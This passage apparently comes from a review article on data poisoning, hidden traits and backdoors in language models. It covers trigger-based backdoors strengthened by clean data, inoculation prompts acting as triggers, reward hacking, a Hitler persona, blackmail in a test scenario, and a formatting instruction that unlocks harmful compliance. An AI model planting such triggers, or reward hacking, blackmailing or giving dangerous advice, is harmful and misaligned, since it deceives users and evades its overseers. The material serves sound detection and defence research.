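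SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had almost no effect on Llama students under standard training. These students began to show the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 extra tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent the input tokens. A retraining test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe, since the same data may produce the trait under different training settings.

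The method also worked on ordinary text. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses and selected 25,000 that subtly favoured sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all of the five models they tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model could identify the trait. Prompts from randomly selected pairs almost never pointed to either trait.

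However, a recovered prompt can contain invented material. One prompt correctly described flattering the user but also mentioned being judgmental about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's strongest effect, and Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that researchers had designed to have a dominant effect.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) describes STIFLE, a method that searches for an unknown trait in the changes to a student model's weights. One teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune the same starting model separately on each. STIFLE assumes that the trait changes the weights in nearly the same way every time, while the skills learned vary with the dataset.

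Let Δⱼ be the change in the weights after training on dataset j, Δ̄ the average change, and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary around that average. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the first carrying the trait and the second a skill, and four datasets change them by (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 8) and (1.1, 8). The average change is (1, 5), which points mostly towards the skill. Because the two weights vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides each weight's average change by its variance. The variances are 0.01 and 9, so the result is (100, 0.56), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

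The researchers can identify the trait without knowing it in advance by amplifying this direction in a fine-tuned model and reading the output. In tests with Qwen2.5 7B and teacher models that preferred particular animals, the models with the amplified direction mentioned the animal in response to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and had almost no effect on task performance.

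STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. A teacher's habit of writing short answers could be just as consistent across tasks as a hidden preference, so a person still has to interpret the result. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, so it won't work for a developer who has downloaded only one dataset from an unknown source.

Egan and colleagues argue that if a trait varies too much between datasets for STIFLE to find, it is also unlikely to appear reliably in the student and is therefore less dangerous. This is plausible for a general preference but not for a backdoor. An attacker could put triggered examples into only one of a teacher's datasets. The resulting behaviour would vary between datasets, but it could still appear every time a user supplied the trigger.

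## When poisoned examples work only alongside clean ones

Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples that taught a model little or nothing by themselves created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. They call this *homeopathic learning*, after the belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. The result is surprising because clean examples would be expected to weaken the poison or make no difference. In a subliminal-learning experiment by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, which Clarke and colleagues cite, the trait almost stopped passing to the student once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

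### Learning German from lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher is Qwen3 8B. It produces the poisoned examples by continuing lists of numbers for a user called Michael, with a system prompt telling it to answer only in German. It produces the clean examples by continuing lists for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. As in the cat experiment, the researchers kept only correctly formatted lists, so the training data contain no German words. They then gave the students, also Qwen3 8B, ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

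Students trained on only 5,000 poisoned examples, or on only clean examples, never answered in German. Students trained on the same 5,000 poisoned examples plus 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

The added data also made training about twenty times longer, which could itself have caused the German answers. So Clarke and colleagues trained students on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for the same 8,210 steps, and the students still didn't answer in German. Even training on 100,000 different poisoned examples produced German in at most 4% of answers, and it did so about as often for unfamiliar names as for Michael.

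They also fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. A second set of runs, with newly generated data, peaked at 46% with 35% poisoned. The rise and fall in the rate therefore looks reliable, but the height and position of the peak do not.

The German result has the same structure as the paired toy dataset. The interaction between the 5,000 poisoned examples and the 100,000 clean ones is 72 points, and each group has a Shapley value of 36 points. Half the credit for the backdoor therefore goes to the clean examples, which are number lists that an unmodified model wrote for other people.

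Many of the poisoned examples are also redundant. With the same number of clean examples, 1,500 poisoned ones gave a rate of 70%, so removing 3,500 of the 5,000 would hardly change the result.

### Birds, reward hacks and digits

To test whether homeopathic learning occurs outside subliminal learning, Clarke and colleagues used the old bird names from Audubon's book, which involve no teacher model. The poisoned examples were requests starting with "Michael" and answered with obsolete names, while the clean examples started with "James" or "Alice" and were answered with names from the same book that are still in use. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3 8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to requests starting with "Michael". Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9%.

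The judge in this experiment was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had marked as 19th-century in similar runs with Gemma 3 4B, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained just a few old-fashioned fragments. If the same share held for Qwen, the 71.9% would fall to about 40%, which is still a large increase.

A harmful version of the experiment uses *inoculation prompting*, a method for training a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw. During training, the developer adds an instruction to the prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the example of maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still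 answers in English once the instruction is removed. The researchers suggest the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to *reward hacking*, which means exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing it. They fine-tuned a model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks under normal prompts.

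The inoculation prompt can become a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* uses its title phrase for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, it gave the name Hitler 31% of the time. Adding an inoculation system prompt during training, about adopting an unexpected character in roleplay, brought this rate close to zero in nine of ten runs when the prompt was absent at test time. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in those nine models. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some of them.

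Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen this effect. Their poisoned examples were reward hacks under an inoculation prompt in which the only goal was to pass the grading script. In one, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says the score will depend on the proportion of technical terms. The response is just a string of technical terms. The clean examples were Qwen3 8B's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt.

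Each dataset had 970 examples. After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3% before training. With 20% poisoned and 80% clean examples, the rate was 15.7%. One of these answers told the user to just wait after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. The researchers reported each run at its worst epoch, but this can explain only a small part of the increase, because picking the worst of five epochs for models trained on clean data alone gave 5.4%, about one point above the model before training.

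The last experiment used a small image classifier that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They tested whether the patch made the classifier mistake a 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7. It did so for 9.8% of test images, and for 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data.

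| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples without clean ones | With clean examples | With clean examples, no trigger in the test prompt or image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Reward hacks | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits | Mistakes another digit for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

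The language-model rows are for Qwen3 8B. The number of training steps was the same throughout the reward-hack and digit experiments, so longer training cannot explain those increases.

### Which ingredients matter

The trigger is essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number examples, the German rate was 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names.

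The clean examples also have to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, reduced the German rate to zero. Replacing only half of the lists weakened the backdoor without removing it. The rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model answered the instructions, and to 10.4% with Alpaca's own answers. In the bird experiment, general instructions had no effect. The most effective clean data there were modern names for the same birds, which gave a persona rate of 60.1% with 200 poisoned examples out of 5,000. Names of other birds gave about 40%.

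In the reward-hack experiment, the clean data did not have to match the poisoned examples so closely to raise the misalignment rate. The rate was 15.7% with the original clean data, 9.7% with Alpaca, 6.7% with no clean data and 6.0% with school maths problems. Reward hacks cover a wide range of short tasks, so a general instruction set like Alpaca probably overlaps with them more than it does with lists of numbers.

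The model needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones produced no German, 500 gave a final rate of 18%, and 650 gave 32.7%. This threshold depends on the batch size. With 500 poisoned examples, batches of 16, 32 and 64 never produced the behaviour, even though smaller batches mean more training steps. The behaviour began to appear at 128 and 256, where a batch contains roughly one poisoned example on average. Adding more clean data can therefore make the attack less effective when there are very few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned lists and a batch size of 128, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but zero and 2% with 200,000.

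The choice of optimiser made a large difference. Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor with AdamW, a version of Adam, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent at any of three learning rates. In the bird experiment, Qwen3 8B picked up a weak persona with plain gradient descent, but showed it about as often without the trigger name as with it. The researchers acknowledge that these runs may have trained too little. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives that possibility some support, since plain gradient descent did pass on traits in its experiments given enough data.

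LoRA does not seem essential here either. Gemma learned the backdoor at every rank from 1 to 64 and with full fine-tuning. But six of the nine fully fine-tuned models later stopped answering in German, while none of nine comparable LoRA models did. The two methods used different learning rates, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

Apart from the digit classifier, all these results come from two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and from poisoned data that the researchers constructed. Nearly all the language-model runs used LoRA. Nobody has tested the effect in pre-training or with full fine-tuning of a larger model. Most experiments used the name Michael as the trigger and did not test similar names, so how precisely the models learned the trigger is unknown.

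### Two explanations for the same data

Every poisoned number example includes a list to continue and a trigger, the name Michael. The teacher's German instruction slightly changes its choice of numbers, and a student can account for that change by associating the German tendency with either number lists or Michael. Both associations fit the poisoned data equally well, but only the one with Michael would affect a conversation in which he asks for a story. Clean examples contain number lists without the German tendency, so they provide evidence against associating it with number lists.

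Clarke and colleagues express this idea as a *ridge regression*, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Let the strength of the teacher's trait be 1, and let b_task and b_trig be the parts that the student attributes to the task and the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and leaving out random noise, the student minimises

$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

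The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, which show none of the trait. Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. The penalty a is much smaller than c because the task affects the whole prompt and response, so attaching the trait to the task takes only a small change in the weights. Attaching the trait to the trigger, which is only a name, takes a larger change.

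Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})=(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

Solving for b_trig gives L, the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the denominator is 1 + 0.3 + 30, so L is about 0.03 and the student attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. The model assumes only that the rate of German answers rises with L, not that L predicts the percentage, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% means little.

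The formula also reproduces several of the other results. If q is zero, clean data has no effect. If there are only 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 0.25 however much clean data is added. For a large dataset of fixed size, L is highest when the poisoned share is

$$x^*=\frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

which is one half for perfectly matched data and less for anything else. The measured peak at 30% corresponds to a q of about 0.18. That seems low for clean prompts that differ from the poisoned ones mainly in the name, though the position of the peak is uncertain.

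Measurements of the models' activations give some support to the explanation that clean data shifts the trait from the task to the trigger, though they compare only two students. The German system prompt shifts Qwen's activations by 736 at the layer the researchers report. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned examples had moved a little in the same direction for every kind of prompt, by 100 with the name Michael and 51 with other names. A student trained on 5,000 of those examples plus the clean data had moved by 600 in that direction with Michael and hardly at all with other names.

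### What the regression model cannot explain

Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had enough poisoned examples. This contradicts the formula, in which poisoned data alone can never raise L above a/(a + c), or about 0.03 with the values above. Gemma's average peak rate was 26% with 50,000 poisoned examples, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000, and it never used German for other names. Clean data was therefore necessary only from a few thousand to about 50,000 poisoned examples for Gemma, and from about 500 to more than 100,000 for Qwen.

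The regression also fails when the researchers add the trigger at a different stage, because it treats data made either way as identical. In the main experiment, the teacher sees the name Michael while writing its numbers. When the researchers inserted the name afterwards, 30,000 poisoned examples by themselves made Qwen answer Michael in German between 28% and 70% of the time.

More data does not always raise the misalignment rate, although the formula implies that it does. In another experiment, a teacher model trained to be misaligned only towards Michael wrote both the poisoned and the clean lists. A mixture of 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a misalignment rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave only 26%. The formula also leaves out batches and the optimiser, which both affect the result.

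Ordinary subliminal learning is also hard to explain with the regression. In the usual cat experiment, the student shows a preference for cats in conversation without any trigger. But the regression is based on the assumption that chat prompts have nothing in common with the number task, so a trait attached to the task should never appear there.

The formula's treatment of the penalty is also doubtful. In the formula, a stronger penalty multiplies a and c by the same factor, which lowers L, but Feng and colleagues found that penalties on weight changes increased the transfer of a cat preference. With 10,000 number lists, a rank-256 LoRA student barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with a well-chosen one it did about as well as a rank-8 student or better. Their data had no trigger, so this does not directly contradict the formula, but it suggests that such penalties affect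 hidden traits in ways that a regression with two coefficients does not capture.

### When clean data does nothing, weakens the trait or confines it

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs. This is compatible with homeopathic learning, because the untriggered refusals already in their fine-tuning data provided the contrast with the poisoned examples. The added ordinary instructions resemble the poisoned examples much less than the refusals do, so according to the regression they should make little difference.

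As with the mixtures of good and bad health advice, clean data weakened the trait in Schrodi's experiment because nothing in the prompt distinguished the two kinds of example. Using a dataset of risky financial advice, Clarke and colleagues found one case where clean data weakened the trait and one where it did not. After training on 1,500 pieces of advice without a trigger, Qwen3 8B gave misaligned answers to 19–25% of unrelated questions. Adding 30,000 general instructions to the training data lowered this to 3.4–6.4%, about the level of the untrained model. When the poisoned examples carried an inoculation prompt as a trigger, the model trained with the same instructions still gave misaligned answers 49–54% of the time with the trigger, and 3.3–5.4% without it.

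Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic effect with the financial advice, which was harmful enough to misalign the model by itself. The clean data only confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Backdoors in the Qwen3-4B agent experiments also fired without their trigger more often when there were few benign examples.

*Conditional misalignment* reports that misaligned behaviour can also be confined to particular contexts when nobody has planted a trigger. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under a system prompt that asked for answers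 as Python strings, and less than 0.4% of the time without it. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on bad data changes both a model's general tendencies and its behaviour in particular contexts, and that clean data mainly suppresses the general change.

The digit classifier shows that clean data can both confine and create a behaviour in the same model. The researchers poisoned only the digits 0 to 4. When they trained the classifier without clean data, it answered 7 for almost all of those digits with the patch and for 83.5% of them without it. Adding clean images stopped it from answering 7 when the patch was absent, but it still did so when the patch was present. The same clean images also made the patch work as a trigger on the other digits. The apparent effect of clean data therefore depends partly on which digits the researchers test.

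Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, give a different explanation of why some behaviours stay in their training context. They propose that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour in every other role. On this account, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the default itself, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a more unusual prompt mainly changes a persona specific to that context. Across 15 system prompts and four behaviours, the further a prompt moved the model's activations from the default before training, the less widely the trained behaviour spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

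Their method for confining a behaviour adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\big)\right]$$

Here f₀ is the original model, f_θ the model in training and s₀ the default prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the answers of the model in training have moved from the original model's under that prompt. A simpler version mixes the original model's answers under the default prompt into the training data, which amounts to adding clean examples. Zhao and colleagues tried both versions on a model trained to reward hack under a generic assistant prompt. With the clean answers mixed in, Qwen3 4B's hacking rate under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 9.2%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 85.1%.

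They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, with a trigger in every system prompt. When the trigger was a random code string, the model gave misaligned answers 60.7% of the time with the string and 49.3% without it, so the string barely worked as a trigger. With the penalty, the rates were 61.3% with the string and 4.6% without it. Three other triggers gave similar results. The penalty protects users who never enter the trigger, but it also makes the backdoor much harder to discover, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would see far fewer misaligned answers.

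## What filtering can and cannot remove

Confining a behaviour leaves it in the model, so a developer who wants to remove it has to change the training data. Filtering has worked well in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes with the same scoring methods. It tends to work when the fine-tuning data openly show the behaviour, and to fail when the model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning.

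### A trigger that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri removed much of a backdoor-like behaviour that had arisen by accident. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer released copies from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, even when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added the word limit.

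The formatting instruction therefore works like a trigger. To find the training pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri had a language model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 on which only the DPO model complied, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They then passed both models' responses through the model from before DPO. If a(x, y) is its average activation over a response y to a prompt x, the direction of the behaviour is

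$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left[a(q_k,y_k^{\text{after}})-a(q_k,y_k^{\text{before}})\right]$$

where the two responses come from the models after and before DPO. Each training pair has a direction of its own, the activation for the accepted response minus the activation for the rejected one. Its score is the cosine similarity between that direction and b. In the highest-scoring pairs, the prompt was usually crude or sexually explicit, the accepted response complied and the rejected response refused.

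Xiao and Aranguri used a probe to rank 378,000 preference pairs, removed the top 30,000 (about 8%), and repeated DPO. On 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a judge model or a gradient-based method reduced the rate less, although both methods did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, once built, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge. The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one at maths and following instructions, but refused harmless requests slightly more often.

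Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top 30,000 pairs worked better than removing them, cutting harmful responses by 78% while slightly reducing maths performance. The dataset contained some pairs that favoured compliance and others that favoured refusal. Removing a pair that favoured compliance therefore shifted the balance towards refusal, and swapping its labels shifted it further. The planted-fact experiment had a similar balance between true and false examples, which may be why deleting a modest number of examples had a large effect in both experiments.

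Removing whole sources gave the largest reduction, 84%. Twenty language models had written the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair with a response from any of the four that seemed most responsible for the behaviour. If the twenty contributed equally, this removed about 37% of the pairs, far more than the 8% removed by score. They also tried several ways of ranking the models, each of which gave a different four, and 84% was the best result. Dropping sources clearly worked here, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than removing an equal number of high-scoring pairs.

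### Keeping only the safest data

A developer can also use the ranking to keep only the examples that look safest. Kowal and colleagues tried this on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2 7B on all of the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

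A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest also scored 67 for instruction-following, with an evil score of 0.8. The filter needs only the activations of the model before fine-tuning. The model gained as much measured ability as the one trained on the full dataset, with about a sixth of the increase in evil. Redundancy in the data helps the developer here, because the other 95% was unnecessary for following instructions.

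However, the evil scores are all very low, and 0.8 is the best result from many combinations of method and dataset size. Training on 5% of the data for one epoch also takes only a twentieth as many steps, and the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so part of the improvement may come from training less. The right comparison would be a model trained on a random 5% of the data.

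### Filtering bad advice from ordinary conversation

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on behaviours that fine-tuning normally produces. They began with a case where they knew which examples should be removed. They mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.72% of test questions. They then used each scoring method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove before retraining.

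| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% |

Reckless financial advice is easy to recognise, and the judge, which read each example, found 97.3% of the bad ones. The 163 it missed were under 3% of the 6,000 remaining examples, too few to make the model give any misaligned answers in 800 attempts. About 24% of the examples left by the probe were bad, close to the 25% at which Wang and colleagues first saw mild misalignment from health advice in GPT-4o.

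The result for EK-FAC, the approximate influence function, is harder to explain. It left 191 fewer bad examples than the activation method, which scores an example by how far fine-tuning shifted its activations in the direction associated with the behaviour. Yet the model trained on the data EK-FAC left had twice the misalignment rate. With 800 answers per model, the difference of six percentage points is about four standard errors, so the sampling of answers probably didn't cause it, though variation between training runs could have.

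The result of filtering also depends on which examples remain, not just on how many bad ones do. The bad advice that EK-FAC missed may have had an unusually strong effect on the model, or the ordinary conversations it deleted may have been especially good at counteracting bad advice. In either case the ranking would have failed, since an influence function is supposed to measure those effects.

EK-FAC did better for Paulo and colleagues, whose mixture was also half bad advice. It filtered at least as well as WildGuard and separated good from bad advice more accurately than in the financial test. If the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, the accuracy Paulo and colleagues report implies that removing the highest-scoring half would catch about 84% of the bad advice, compared with the 71% EK-FAC caught in the financial test.

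Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Paulo and colleagues calculated influence on the contrast between aligned and misaligned answers, to make the scores specific to misalignment. Their good and bad examples were both advice, while Rosser and Lee mixed financial advice with conversations on many subjects, so more irrelevant differences could affect a gradient score. Paulo and colleagues also averaged over 12 training runs.

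Kowal and colleagues found that gradient methods have an advantage when the training data don't resemble the tested behaviour, as with the maths mistakes they studied. Bad financial advice is much closer to the misaligned answers being tested for, which favours probes and judges. EK-FAC's poor result is therefore a reason to check influence scores on known data before relying on them, but not to abandon them.

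### Seven habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee showed that three of their four methods worked on financial advice, then applied all four to ordinary fine-tuning data. They started from a copy of OLMo 3 7B that had finished mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and written reasoning. To save compute, they trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the developer's fine-tuning data.

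They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training:

- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the model was retrained without the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents, then scored on its answers to 100 questions. Removing the top 10% reduced the behaviour no more than removing a random 10%, except for refusal. Removing the top 25% gave somewhat larger reductions but rarely beat the random control. In a longer test, removing more and more of the documents that the judge linked to presenting both sides reduced that behaviour, but no faster than removing documents at random.

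Removing 2,500 of the 25,000 documents had no effect on how often the model told users that their feelings were valid, even though such wording is rare in the dataset. Only about 50 documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain "feeling" at all. The judge might well have missed some of the 50, because it was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference to the user. Deleting every document with such wording would be a more direct test.

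Removing the documents that the probe linked to ethical frameworks greatly reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on the other six behaviours. The training run had largely failed to produce an assistant. A filter can appear to remove a behaviour when it has only made training less effective, and measuring several unrelated behaviours makes this easy to detect.

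Rosser and Lee also trained models on coding problems alone, and on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase. When the coding data also included the quarter of documents most associated with refusal, the model refused again, more often than a model trained on the full sample without the top 10%.

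Xiao and Aranguri also study refusal. It may be unusually easy to filter because it depends on recognisable examples, in which a harmful request is followed by refusal or compliance. Coding problems contain nothing similar, and an assistant that simply tries to be helpful would comply with harmful requests.

### Behaviours that fine-tuning teaches and behaviours it elicits

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why the other behaviours survived. Fine-tuning may have *taught* the model these behaviours through a faint signal spread across all the data, much as thousands of number lists can pass on a preference for cats. Or it may have *elicited* them, because the mid-trained model already contained assistant characters with these habits and almost any assistant-like data would bring them out.

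If the behaviour comes from a faint signal in the fine-tuning data, replacing enough of that data, for instance with responses from another model, would remove it. If fine-tuning instead elicits something the model learned earlier, any dataset that produces a competent assistant may produce the behaviour too, and the developer would have to change the earlier training or train directly against the behaviour.

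Rosser and Lee looked for the habits in the mid-trained model because models trained only on code would behave the same way under either explanation. Only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 49% after their shortened fine-tuning and 98% for the developer's finished model. A behaviour could therefore seem new after fine-tuning just because the mid-trained model rarely gave a usable answer.

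Rosser and Lee corrected for this by starting the model's written reasoning with "Okay", or by counting only usable answers. Both changes moved the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one on every behaviour, and on some they removed the difference. Clear differences remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on code. In another test, both models continued a response that had been cut off just before the behaviour appeared. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours, but refusal and validating feelings seemed to come from fine-tuning.

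This is fairly good evidence that the political lean and the habit of presenting both sides are elicited, but the samples are small, with only 4 to 30 usable answers per behaviour from the mid-trained model. Elicitation also can't explain the habit of validating feelings, which fine-tuning appears to teach but filtering did not remove. A faint signal or many interchangeable documents would fit that result better.

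OLMo could have acquired its habits before fine-tuning, because its 100 billion tokens of mid-training data included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that the developer later reused for fine-tuning. Deleting documents from the fine-tuning set does not remove the copies in the mid-training data. To test how much this mattered, Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment with a copy of the model from before mid-training. After four times as much training, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours.

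Filtering worked somewhat better on this model for the two behaviours tested, presenting both sides and validating feelings. The effect was clearest for validating feelings when 10% of the documents were removed. Training only on code or reasoning also reproduced the behaviours less fully than before. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had supplied some of the habits. But the retrained models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so some of the improvement may again come from poorer training.

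The rerun does not show where the remaining habits came from, because before fine-tuning, the model without mid-training gave a usable assistant answer only 0.6% of the time, too rarely to check whether it already had those habits. The two explanations can also both be true. One commenter on the post suggested that small features spread across the text make a certain persona more prominent, and that the behaviour comes with that persona. If so, removing every document that shows the behaviour would leave most of the cause in place.

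Other commenters fairly objected that the title overstates the finding, since "data filtering" often means filtering pre-training data, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also used one model family, a small sample of the data and a LoRA, and 100 answers per behaviour are too few to detect a modest advantage over random removal. Failing to reduce a behaviour by 10% of its rate would be weak evidence, but seeing no visible difference after removing a quarter of the data is more informative.

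The most disputed result concerns bold text. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many of its responses as before. A commenter who tried a quick replication with Claude found that removing bold from the right documents did reduce its use, and that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its responses, far more than in the original measurements. The commenter thought that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding data, but the post describes editing all of the data. Until someone repeats the experiment with shared code and questions, it is better not to draw strong conclusions from it.

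### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports similar failures in a much stronger model. Fine-tuning data matter a great deal for Gemini, since versions with only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released models on a range of safety tests. Yet removing undesirable responses from the fine-tuning data often had little effect.

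Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) investigates why these filters fail by varying the source of the training responses. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, using either the original responses or ones written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses often doubted that the year was 2026 and often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the original responses were used. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have made the difference.

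For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, OLMo's response, Gemini's response or both mentioned a date. Using OLMo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about dates. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's other responses, the confusion remained almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

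Deleting the 734 examples would suggest that they were irrelevant, while replacing them would suggest that they controlled the behaviour. Both conclusions are correct because the two tests measure different things. After deletion, the model has no examples about dates and generalises from Gemini's other 9,266 responses, which apparently favour the same confusion. After replacement, it has hundreds of examples of how to treat dates normally. So the original examples can be redundant even though replacing them with good ones is an effective remedy.

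Replacement also did more than deletion when Xiao and Aranguri swapped preference labels and when Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to unanswerable questions. If a developer can obtain good responses, repairing flagged examples is therefore often better than deleting them. The replacements need care, because the model also learns habits from them. In the blackmail test, adding Gemini's responses to 89 prompts, under 1% of the data, raised the rate.

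### Choosing what to filter

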